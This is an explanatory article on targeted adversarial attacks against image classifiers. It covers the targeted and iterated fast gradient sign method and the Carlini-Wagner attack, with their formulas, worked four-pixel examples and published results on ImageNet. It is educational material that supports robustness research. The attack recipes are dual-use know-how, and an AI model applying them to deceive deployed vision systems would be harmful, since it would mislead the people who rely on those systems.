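# Targeted FGSM and targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, and what large perturbations do to an image

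## What a targeted attack on an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many simple arithmetic steps using numbers, called weights, that are learned from labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model get it wrong, usually while the picture still looks unchanged to a person. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label in advance. For example, if the attacker wants the classifier to label a photograph of a dog "airplane", any other wrong label counts as a failure.

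Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered this weakness in deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their method already searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) credits Biggio and colleagues with discovering the weakness independently in the same year, and dates attacks on simpler, linear spam filters to 2004.

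The two best-known later methods are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, which was designed for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the slower Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to keep the change to the image small.

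### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel has red, green and blue channels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Inception v3, a network that recognises the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection, takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, so its input x is a vector of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a vector of the same length, and submits x + δ. Every entry of the sum must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid picture.

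The network turns x into one score per class. These scores are the logits, Z(x), and they can be any real numbers, negative ones included. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), the paper that introduced Inception v3, describes them as unnormalised log-probabilities. A last step, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

Suppose a toy classifier with three classes gives a picture the logits 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "lorry". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 0.37, which sum to 62.4, so the probabilities are 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. The model outputs the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves the order. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the gaps between logits. An attacker who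 wants "lorry" therefore has to close a gap of 5 to "cat" without letting "dog" get ahead.

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model does on a given label. For a single label, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that label, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) write it in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. In the toy case, the loss is 0.13 for "cat" and 5.13 for "lorry". Training lowers the loss for the correct label over many pictures. The computer works out how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The list of these rates of change is the gradient, and the procedure for computing it is backpropagation.

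An attacker runs the same procedure but keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the pixels. With "lorry" as the label, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for "lorry": +0.876 for "cat", +0.118 for "dog" and −0.994 for "lorry". Raising the "lorry" logit lowers the loss, and so does lowering the other two. Backpropagation then carries these three slopes back through the layers to compute a slope for every input channel, of which Inception v3 has 268,203. Each slope's sign shows whether brightening that channel slightly would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how fast.

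A targeted attack changes the pixels to lower the loss for the label the attacker wants, rather than to raise the loss for the current label, as an attacker does when any error will do.

### How to measure the change

The literature mostly measures how small a perturbation is with one of three norms, each of which reduces a vector to a single length. For example, two pixels of a color image have six channel values, so a perturbation to them has six entries, such as δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0, 0, 0.12).

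| Norm | How to compute it | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the entries that are not zero | 3 |
| L2 | √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0.12²) | 0.13 |
| L-infinity | Take the largest entry, ignoring its sign | 0.12 |

The L0 distance in this example is three if we count colour channels and two if we count pixels. Carlini and Wagner count pixels because they think it makes little sense to assume that an attacker can change one colour of a pixel but not another.

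The L2 norm of a uniform change grows with the size of the picture, while its L-infinity norm does not. If every channel of every pixel shifts by ε, the L-infinity norm is ε, and the L2 norm is ε times the square root of the total number of channels. For Inception v3 that root is about 518, so a shift of 0.0314 in every channel has an L-infinity norm of 0.0314 and an L2 norm of 16.2. Switching a single channel from black to full brightness gives 1 in both norms. Figures in different norms therefore cannot be compared directly, and comparing L2 distances between small and large pictures takes some care. An ImageNet picture has 114 times as many pixels as a handwritten digit from MNIST, another standard test set.

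Goodfellow and colleagues preferred L-infinity because a sensible classifier should not react when every channel changes by less than the image format can record. Digital images commonly store each channel in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. Carlini and Wagner used all three norms and acknowledged that none matches human perception perfectly.

The 8-bit format is also why papers use two pixel scales. Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the mathematics is simpler on a scale from 0 to 1, so papers convert between them by dividing by 255. A common limit on the L-infinity norm is ε = 8/255, which *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks, gives as its example of a preset budget. This limit lets each channel change by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, or 0.0314 on the 0 to 1 scale. For example, a channel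 that starts at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. On the 0 to 1 scale, it starts at 0.471 and may end between 0.439 and 0.502.

An ε given without its scale can mislead. Kurakin and colleagues measure ε in whole pixel levels from 0 to 255, so their ε = 16 is 0.063 on the 0 to 1 scale. The most famous picture in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper has ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts pixels to real numbers. On the 0 to 1 scale that bit would be 1/255, or 0.0039, so reading the 0.007 on that scale overstates the change by nearly a factor of two.

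### What counts as success

The source class s is the label the model gives the unaltered picture, and the target class t is the label the attacker wants. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs t, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any label other than s.

Some papers measure the error against the model's original prediction and others against the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out three such definitions and consider them nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the change is small. The definitions differ more for a poor classifier. As Carlini and Wagner point out, if a model is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who may choose the easiest wrong label needs no change on the other 20% of pictures. For ImageNet, they avoided this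 problem by starting only from pictures that Inception v3 had classified correctly. Some papers also use "targeted" more loosely. In Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Frontiers*, a targeted run steers towards t, but any misclassification along the way still counts as a success. Carlini and Wagner's stricter sense, in which only t counts, is the one that matters to an attacker who wants a particular label.

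Attackers have good reason to choose a target class on ImageNet, where many categories barely differ. Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on it can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. To make the classifier mistake a dog for an airplane, an attacker needs to target the airplane class.

Both FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data, and NIST says the main reason to study such a well-informed attacker is to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner consider the assumption realistic, since an attacker without access to the model can train a substitute, attack that, and try the result on the real one.

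A chosen label is harder to reach than just any wrong one, partly because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. The smallest change that causes some error can therefore never be larger than the smallest change that causes misclassification as the target label t. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a shortcut for targeting every wrong label in turn and keeping the closest result. ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes have 999 wrong labels for each image, and *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) singles them out as a case where the difference in difficulty is especially marked.

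A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label. An untargeted attack only has to move an image out of the region for its original label s, so it can cross the nearest boundary. A targeted attack has to move the image into the region for the target label t, which may be small and may lie beyond other regions.

Attacks need a larger change to the image to produce a chosen label than to cause any error. Against Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a mean L2 change of 0.32 for any error and 0.96 for a randomly chosen label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked other networks on three sets of pictures at four sizes. Reaching a 90% success rate with a chosen label took about 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared error on average, or about 1.5 to 2 times the distance. They also proved that the relative increase should vanish as pictures gain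 more pixels, provided that every label keeps a fair share of the space and that the pictures of a class are spread out rather than bunched together. But they found that real pictures are strongly bunched, so the proof cannot account for what happens in practice, though the absolute gap in mean squared error did shrink in their experiments as the pictures grew.

### Two ways to pose the problem

An attacker wants the model to output t and wants δ to be small. These aims conflict because a larger change can usually make the model more confident in its error. Cinà and colleagues treat this as one problem with two objectives, and divide attacks into families according to which objective the attack treats as a fixed limit.

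A fixed-budget attack sets a limit on the size of the change and does what it can within it:

- minimise the loss for t at x + δ
- subject to: the norm of δ is at most ε, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

A minimum-norm attack insists on the label and makes the change as small as possible:

- minimise the norm of δ
- subject to: the model labels x + δ as t, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

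FGSM is a fixed-budget attack that limits the L-infinity norm of the perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack with versions for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms.

The fixed-budget problem does not reward changes smaller than ε, and there may be no change within ε that produces the label t, so an attack can use the whole budget and still fail. The minimum-norm problem requires the label t and looks for the smallest change that produces it, which may be tiny for one image and conspicuous for another. This problem is harder to solve because the label changes abruptly, leaving an optimiser no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the label requirement with a penalty, computed from the logits, that falls smoothly as the logit for t catches up with the others.

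Researchers therefore score the two families differently. For a fixed-budget attack they report a success rate, the share of pictures on which it works at a given ε. For a minimum-norm attack they report the mean or median size of the change. A success rate at 8/255 can't be compared directly with a median distance, but researchers can get either measure from either kind of attack. To get distances from a fixed-budget attack, Cinà and colleagues rerun it on each picture, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success until the smallest ε that works lies between two bounds, then narrow the range by binary search. Carlini and Wagner also searched for the smallest successful ε when they compared FGSM with their own method. To get a success rate from a minimum-norm attack, researchers count the share of distances that fall below the chosen ε, which takes no extra runs.

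Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting that whole curve, because results at a single ε can make a less robust model look better. When they varied ε on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 17 defended models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. They also state that a minimum-norm search is not guaranteed to find the true minimum. Every distance found this way, including Carlini and Wagner's 0.32 and 0.96, is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack may find a smaller one.

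## The targeted fast gradient sign method, step by step

The fast gradient sign method alters a picture in a single move. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, at the unaltered picture, and then shifts every channel by the same amount ε, up or down depending on the sign of its slope. To reach a target class t, the attacker uses

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, t))

J(x, t) is the cross-entropy loss for the label t at the picture x, and ∇J(x, t) is its gradient with respect to the channels. The sign function turns each positive slope into +1 and each negative slope into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The minus sign in front of ε makes the loss for t fall. The attacker then sets any channel below 0 to 0 and any channel above 1 to 1.

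The untargeted version uses the current label s and adds the step instead of subtracting it: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, s)).

### Where the formula comes from

For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each channel's slope times its shift:

J(x + δ, t) ≈ J(x, t) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the gradient, and n is the number of channels. The attacker wants the sum to be as negative as possible, with no shift larger than ε. The L-infinity limit applies to each channel separately, so the attacker can choose each shift independently. A channel with a slope of 0.3 should go down by ε, which lowers the approximate loss by 0.3ε. A channel with a slope of −0.4 should go up by ε, which lowers it by 0.4ε. Even a channel with a slope of 0.0001 should move by ε, because the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest shift, and moving another channel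 by the same amount doesn't increase it. Doing this for every channel gives FGSM. It lowers the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and no other perturbation within the limit lowers it further.

The best step is different under an L2 limit, which constrains all the channels together. Moving the steep channels more then lowers the loss further, and the best step points directly against the gradient: δ = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's L2 norm. For the two channels with slopes 0.3 and −0.4, this step moves them by −0.6ε and +0.8ε and lowers the loss by 0.5ε. FGSM moves both by ε and lowers the loss by 0.7ε, but its L2 norm is 1.41ε, above the limit of ε. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, call the L2 version "fast gradient" and tested it alongside the sign version.

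Either way, the whole attack takes one forward pass through the network and one backpropagation. But it predicts the loss at x + δ from the slopes at x, and the prediction can be inaccurate because in a real network those slopes change between the two points.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues developed FGSM from their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

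The argument starts from a single linear score w·x, which multiplies each channel by a weight and sums the results. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If the attacker sets δ = ε · sign(w), the change in every channel raises the score. With n channels and weights of average magnitude m, the score grows by εmn. This increase grows with the number of channels even though the perturbation's L-infinity norm stays at ε.

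Suppose m is 0.001 and ε is 8/255. A single channel then changes the score by about 0.00003. The 784 pixels of an MNIST digit together change it by 0.025, and the 268,203 channels of an Inception v3 picture change it by 8.4, which would more than close the gap of 5 in the toy classifier from the previous section.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large and each channel moves by ε in a random direction, the typical change in the score is εm√n, or 0.016 instead of 8.4. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They took 100 ImageNet pictures that five networks all classified correctly and altered them by a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels out of 255. The networks still classified 67% to 86% of the pictures correctly after Gaussian noise of that size,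 but only 0% to 13% after untargeted FGSM against the network being tested.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported the linear view with untargeted attacks. The formula is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. Attacks with an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a neural network got 89.4% of MNIST digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They pointed out that engineers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train.

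### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the dimension argument is incomplete. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as a picture grows, the score w·x grows in proportion to n, just as the perturbation's effect does, so the perturbation's share of the score stays constant. They tested this by training linear classifiers on 3s and 7s at two sizes, 28 × 28 and 200 × 200 pixels. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread evenly over the picture, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the large pictures have 51 times as many pixels. The large digits were interpolated copies of the small ones with added noise, so the experiment does not cover pictures whose extra pixels hold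 new detail.

They also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture it classifies is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise, so changing its answer requires turning the right half from black towards white, which a person sees too. Linearity alone doesn't produce adversarial examples. The εmn formula shows how a tiny change per channel can have a large total effect, but whether that effect is large enough to change the classifier's answer depends on how far apart the classes are, which the formula does not predict.

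Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network divides the space of pictures into regions, and its logits are exactly linear inside each region. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every point where the straight line from a picture to its FGSM version crosses into another region. A network that was linear over the whole step would have no crossings. They found many crossings, and more than along lines of the same length in random directions. For normally trained networks on one of their two data sets, the median ratio of crossings in the FGSM direction to crossings in random directions was 1.36.

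Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the line and found an average difference of more than 250%. Many crossings would be consistent with the linear explanation only if the gradient barely changed at each one. They concluded that the explanation rests on a false assumption, and that adversarial directions are unusually non-linear.

Other evidence is more favorable to Goodfellow and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to an adversarial example and recorded the logit of the target class. On 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. They used examples from their own attack rather than FGSM, so they measured along different lines. But both findings can be true even of the same line, because the 250% figure compares whole gradients, with one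 slope per channel, while the change in the target's logit depends only on the combined slope in the direction of travel. Thousands of individual slopes can change while their combined effect keeps the same sign.

It is probably still true that a direction computed at the original picture often keeps working for some distance, but eventually it stops working. When Liu and colleagues moved a picture in the direction that should have made its correct label more likely, the networks began to misclassify it at a much shorter distance than when they moved it in a random direction.

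The weaker claim also has theoretical support, though for simplified networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves the claim in its title, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) attributes the weakness of deep random networks to the functions they compute being very close to linear. These proofs concern untrained networks with random weights, mostly with a single output that is either positive or negative. With only two possible answers, any error is also the targeted one, so the proofs provide little evidence about reaching one chosen label among 1,000. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no universally accepted explanation of adversarial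 examples.

FGSM doesn't depend on settling this, because a rough linear approximation is often good enough to cause an error. Producing a particular wrong label is harder and presents a different problem.

### How the method became a targeted one

Carlini and Wagner give the formula with a target label and credit it to Goodfellow and colleagues. But the formula in the 2014 paper uses the image's correct label and adds the step instead of subtracting it, so it describes an untargeted attack.

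The paper does contain one gradient step towards a chosen class, in an appendix about "rubbish class" examples, which are inputs that a person would not assign to any class. The method starts from Gaussian noise instead of a photograph and adds ε times the gradient of the chosen class's probability. On CIFAR-10, a single try produced the chosen class every time for "frog" and "truck" and 24.7% of the time for "airplane", with an average of 75.3% over all ten classes. The step had a clear effect, since the network had never confidently labelled plain noise as a truck or an airplane.

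A failed try mattered little in that setting, because the attacker could draw fresh noise and try again. For "airplane", this would take about four tries on average. Someone who wants to alter a particular photograph can't do this, because FGSM gives the same result every time for the same picture, target and ε. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that their method might do worse with more classes, since a step towards class i could accidentally raise the score of some other class j.

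*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the targeted formula for photographs and calls it the "one-step target class method". The target is either the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability ("step l.l.") or a random class ("step rnd."). Liu and colleagues set out the same formula that year.

Kurakin and colleagues mainly wanted the method for adversarial training, a defence that adds attacked pictures to the training set so that the network learns to classify them correctly. When they trained a network on untargeted FGSM pictures, it classified 86.2% to 88.7% of such pictures correctly but only 76.6% of unaltered ones. They called this "label leaking". The untargeted step depends on the true label in a simple, predictable way, so the network could learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The targeted step does not use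 the true label, and label leaking disappeared when they trained on it.

### Why one step misses its target

The cross-entropy loss for t falls when t gains on the other classes, but it does not count all of them equally. Its downhill direction is

−∇J(x, t) = Σ pᵢ (∇Zₜ − ∇Zᵢ), summed over every class i other than t

Each term is the direction that raises t's logit relative to one rival's, weighted by the rival's current probability pᵢ. If the model gives the source class s a probability of 99%, nearly the whole sum comes from s. The step is then close to the best way of raising t's logit relative to s's, but a third class k with a probability below 1% has almost no effect on the step, which may raise k's logit even more than t's.

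This happens in a small example where a classifier assigns an image of four grey pixels, all at 0.5, to one of three classes, s, t and k. Its logits are exactly linear in the pixels. Only the differences between logits matter, so the table gives the weights of t and k relative to those of s.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Logit relative to s at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 10 | 10 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
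| k | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −5 |

The starting probabilities are 99.1% for s, 0.2% for t and 0.7% for k. The gradient of the loss for t is (−9.91, −9.91, −1.93, 1.93), so targeted FGSM raises the first three pixels by ε and lowers the fourth by ε. This raises the logit of t relative to that of s by (10 + 10 + 2 + 2)ε = 24ε, and the logit of k relative to that of s by (10 + 10 + 10 + 10)ε = 40ε.

At ε = 0.125, k catches up with s. At ε = 0.25, t catches up with s as well, but by then k is 5 ahead of both. The lead of k over t is 1 + 16ε, which grows until the pixels reach their limits of 0 or 1 at ε = 0.5, so no value of ε makes the classifier output t.

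The curvature that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured does not cause this failure, because the logits here are linear. If the attacker raised pixels 1, 2 and 4 by ε and lowered pixel 3 by ε, the classifier would output t for any ε above 0.375. FGSM also moves every pixel by ε, but it gets the signs of pixels 3 and 4 wrong because it chooses them almost entirely by comparing t with s. This could not happen with two classes, which is why FGSM is exact for logistic regression.

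On ImageNet, k could be any of 998 classes. When Liu and colleagues aimed a one-step attack at a chosen label, using the L2 version with a root-mean-square change of about 23.5 levels, it hit the target on 1% of the pictures for each of five networks. The untargeted version, at the same size, caused an error on 95% to 99% of them. The perturbations were thus easily large enough to change the correct label, but almost always changed it to one other than the target. A slower attack that optimised the picture over 100 steps hit the target every time with a change of about the same size.

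Larger steps did not make the one-step attack work. For a given picture and target, changing ε only moves the image along a straight line (as long as no pixel hits the end of its range), and that line may never enter the target's region. To see how many labels such a line might meet, Liu and colleagues mapped a plane around one picture, containing one network's gradient direction and a random direction. None of the five networks assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels anywhere in it. They used the untargeted gradient and only one picture, so the count may not hold in general. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly found that as they increased ε on a handwritten 4, the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges. This makes it easier to cause an error of any kind but harder to produce a particular label, which may not be on the line.

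### Taking many small steps

The attacker can avoid this trap by taking a small step, computing the gradient again at the new picture, and repeating. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues introduced this iterated version, both for any error and for a chosen target. The targeted form is

x₀ = x

xⱼ₊₁ = clip(xⱼ − α · sign(∇J(xⱼ, t)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, if a channel is more than ε from its original value, the clip function brings it back to that limit. The function also keeps every channel within the valid brightness range. The total change therefore obeys the same L-infinity limit as in the one-step method.

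In the four-pixel example, recomputing the gradient is enough to reach t. The slope of the loss at pixel 3 is 8 times k's probability minus 2 times s's probability, and the slope at pixel 4 is the same with the opposite sign. While k's probability is below a quarter of s's, the slope at pixel 3 is negative and the attack raises that pixel, as FGSM does. Once k's probability passes that point, the slope turns positive, and the attack lowers pixel 3 and raises pixel 4. The table shows the attack with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.4.

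| Step | Pixels 1 and 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | t relative to s | k relative to s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −6.0 | −5 | s |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −4.8 | −3 | s |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −3.6 | −1 | s |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −2.8 | −1 | s |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2.0 | −1 | s |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −1.2 | −1 | s |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.4 | −1 | s |
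| 7 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.65 | +0.4 | −1 | t |

The signs flip after step 2, when k has come within 1 of s. From then on, at every step, pixels 1 and 2 raise k by 1 and pixels 3 and 4 lower it by 1, while t keeps gaining. At step 7 the classifier outputs t, and no pixel has moved by more than 0.35. A single step of 0.35 would have left k ahead of t by 6.6. The smallest limit that allows any perturbation to produce t is just above 0.3125, so the iterated attack comes fairly close, given its coarse steps.

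Pixels 3 and 4 finish only 0.15 from where they began because later steps undid their early movement. Kurakin and colleagues also found in photographs that one-step FGSM moves practically every channel by the full ε, while the iterated attack makes finer changes and does not always use the whole budget.

They set α to one level out of 255 and chose the number of steps as the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε also in levels. That gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 steps at ε = 16, which lets a channel reach its limit with a few steps left over for changes of direction. The attack therefore takes 10 or 20 times as much computation as a single step.

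### What the extra steps gain on ImageNet

In their paper on adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues ran both versions against Inception v3 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, with the least likely class as the target. They tested a normally trained network and one trained on one-step targeted pictures. The table gives the share of pictures each network still classified correctly, with ε in levels out of 255.

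| Network | Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | One step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Normal training | Iterated | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training | One step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial training | Iterated | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Against the normally trained network, the one-step attack causes most of its drop in accuracy at ε = 2, and raising ε to 16 adds almost nothing. Accuracy even rises slightly between ε = 8 and ε = 16. The iterated attack keeps improving as ε grows because it can change direction. At ε = 16, the correct label was still among the network's five most likely answers for 57.2% of the pictures after the one-step attack, and for 4.4% after the iterated attack. One-step accuracy falls to nearly zero at much larger values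 of ε, but perturbations that large also ruin the picture for people.

Adversarial training made the network almost immune to the one-step attack but did very little against the iterated one. Resistance to FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a network would resist an attack that takes more steps within the same perturbation limit.

The iterated attack also lowered accuracy more when it had a target. At ε = 16, the normally trained network still classified 25.9% of the images correctly after the untargeted attack, but only 0.7% after the targeted one. Any perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label also succeeds as an untargeted attack, so the untargeted search must have missed many perturbations within the limit that would have worked.

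All these figures measure lost accuracy, not how often the attack reached its target. If an attack aims at "airplane" and the network classifies the picture as "fire engine", the table counts that as a success. It also counts pictures that the network would have got wrong without any attack. The 70.5% error rate of the one-step attack at ε = 16 could therefore include very few hits on the target. Carlini and Wagner counted these hits on the same kind of network, with randomly chosen targets, and found that the one-step attack reached the target for 2% of the pictures at any ε, and the iterated version for 99%.

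## The Carlini-Wagner attack, step by step

Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack follows the outline of the 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues but replaces nearly every part of that method.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues measured the change by its L2 norm. Since the label itself gives an optimiser no slope to follow, they minimised a sum:

c · ‖δ‖₂ + J(x + δ, t)

J is again the cross-entropy loss for t, and c is a positive number that sets the price of distance. If c is high, the cheapest solution leaves the picture almost alone and the label stays s. If c is low, the loss dominates and the search travels far into t's region. The closest adversarial example lies in between, at the highest c for which the solution still has the label t. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they searched for the minimum c, which would make sense if c multiplied the loss.)

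For each c they ran L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slopes are changing. Their version allows upper and lower limits on each variable, which kept the pixel values valid. They found a close adversarial example for every picture they tried on every network. For example, they made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label a range of photographs "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, less than 2 levels out of 255.

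They pointed out that the method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and a search that only goes downhill can stop at one that is not the lowest.

### Distance plus a margin in logits

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

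The inner maximum is the highest logit among the classes other than t. Subtracting t's logit gives a gap that is positive when another class has a higher logit than t and negative when t has the highest. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, where κ, the confidence parameter, is a lead in logits that the attacker chooses. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when t's logit equals the highest of the others. Moving deeper into t's region doesn't lower f any further, so only the distance term matters from then on.

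Here c multiplies the loss, so increasing c puts more weight on reaching the target label and less on keeping the change small. The attacker wants the smallest c that still produces the target label.

The four-pixel example from the previous section starts with all four pixels at 0.5, t's logit 6 below s's, and k's logit 5 below s's. The logits are linear, so the sum has a single minimum for each c, which we can work out by hand.

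| c | Pixels 1 and 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | t relative to s | k relative to s | L2 norm of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.700 | 0.540 | 0.460 | −1.84 | −0.20 | 0.288 |
| 0.07 | 0.765 | 0.485 | 0.515 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.094 or more | 0.8125 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0 | 0.451 |

At c = 0.04, s still has the largest logit apart from t's, so f depends only on the gap between s and t. The attack raises pixel 3 and lowers pixel 4, making the same mistake as FGSM. From about c = 0.042, the logits of s and k are level, and reducing f means lowering both relative to t's. Pixel 3 then decreases and ends below its starting value. At c = 0.094 all three logits are equal, and even a tiny further step gives the label t.

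The perturbation is (0.3125, 0.3125, −0.0625, 0.0625), with an L2 norm of 0.451. The iterated attack in the previous section ended with an L2 norm of 0.539, about 19% larger, but it was subject to an L-infinity limit and did not minimize the L2 norm. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.416 would be enough to make t's score equal to s's, but k would still score higher than both.

Raising c above 0.094 does not change the minimum in this example, because f is already flat at zero. On a real network, it can change the result. When c is large, the first steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest, and the distance term has almost no effect on them. The search may then end in a local minimum far from the original image.

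### What κ does

With κ = 0, the attack stops at the decision boundary, where t's logit only ties with the highest other logit. A positive κ makes the attack stop further inside t's region. In the four-pixel example, κ = 2 requires t's logit to exceed those of both s and k by 2. The smallest perturbation that achieves this is (0.4375, 0.4375, −0.1875, 0.1875), and its L2 norm is 0.673, about 49% more than with κ = 0. The smallest useful c rises to 0.156. The larger perturbation raises t's softmax probability to 79%, from a third at the three-way tie.

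At κ = 3, pixels 1 and 2 reach full brightness, and no valid picture gives t a larger lead over both rivals. The search therefore fails if the attacker sets κ higher.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main experiments and raised it when they wanted adversarial examples that would also fool a second network.

### Keeping the pixels valid

L-BFGS can handle limits on each pixel, but most optimisers for neural networks cannot. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways round this.

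Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step, then sets any pixel below 0 to 0 and any pixel above 1 to 1. This clipping can disrupt an optimiser with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, because it changes the image between steps and the optimiser doesn't account for the change.

Clipped gradient descent lets the variables take any value and clips them only inside f. Once a variable is well above 1, small changes to it don't affect the clipped picture, so the slope of f with respect to that variable is zero. The search therefore has no gradient from f for lowering the variable, even when lowering it would help.

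The method they adopted replaces each pixel with a new variable w:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh turns any real number into one between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. The picture therefore stays valid whatever value the optimiser gives w. In the four-pixel example, pixel 1 starts at 0.5 (w = 0) and reaches 0.8125 (w = 0.733). Pure black and pure white correspond to infinite values of w, so Carlini and Wagner's code uses a scale factor slightly different from ½.

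The slope of tanh shrinks towards the ends of the range but never reaches zero. A small change in w shifts the value of a pixel at 0.99 about 25 times less than that of a pixel at 0.5, so pixels that start nearly black or nearly white change slowly at first.

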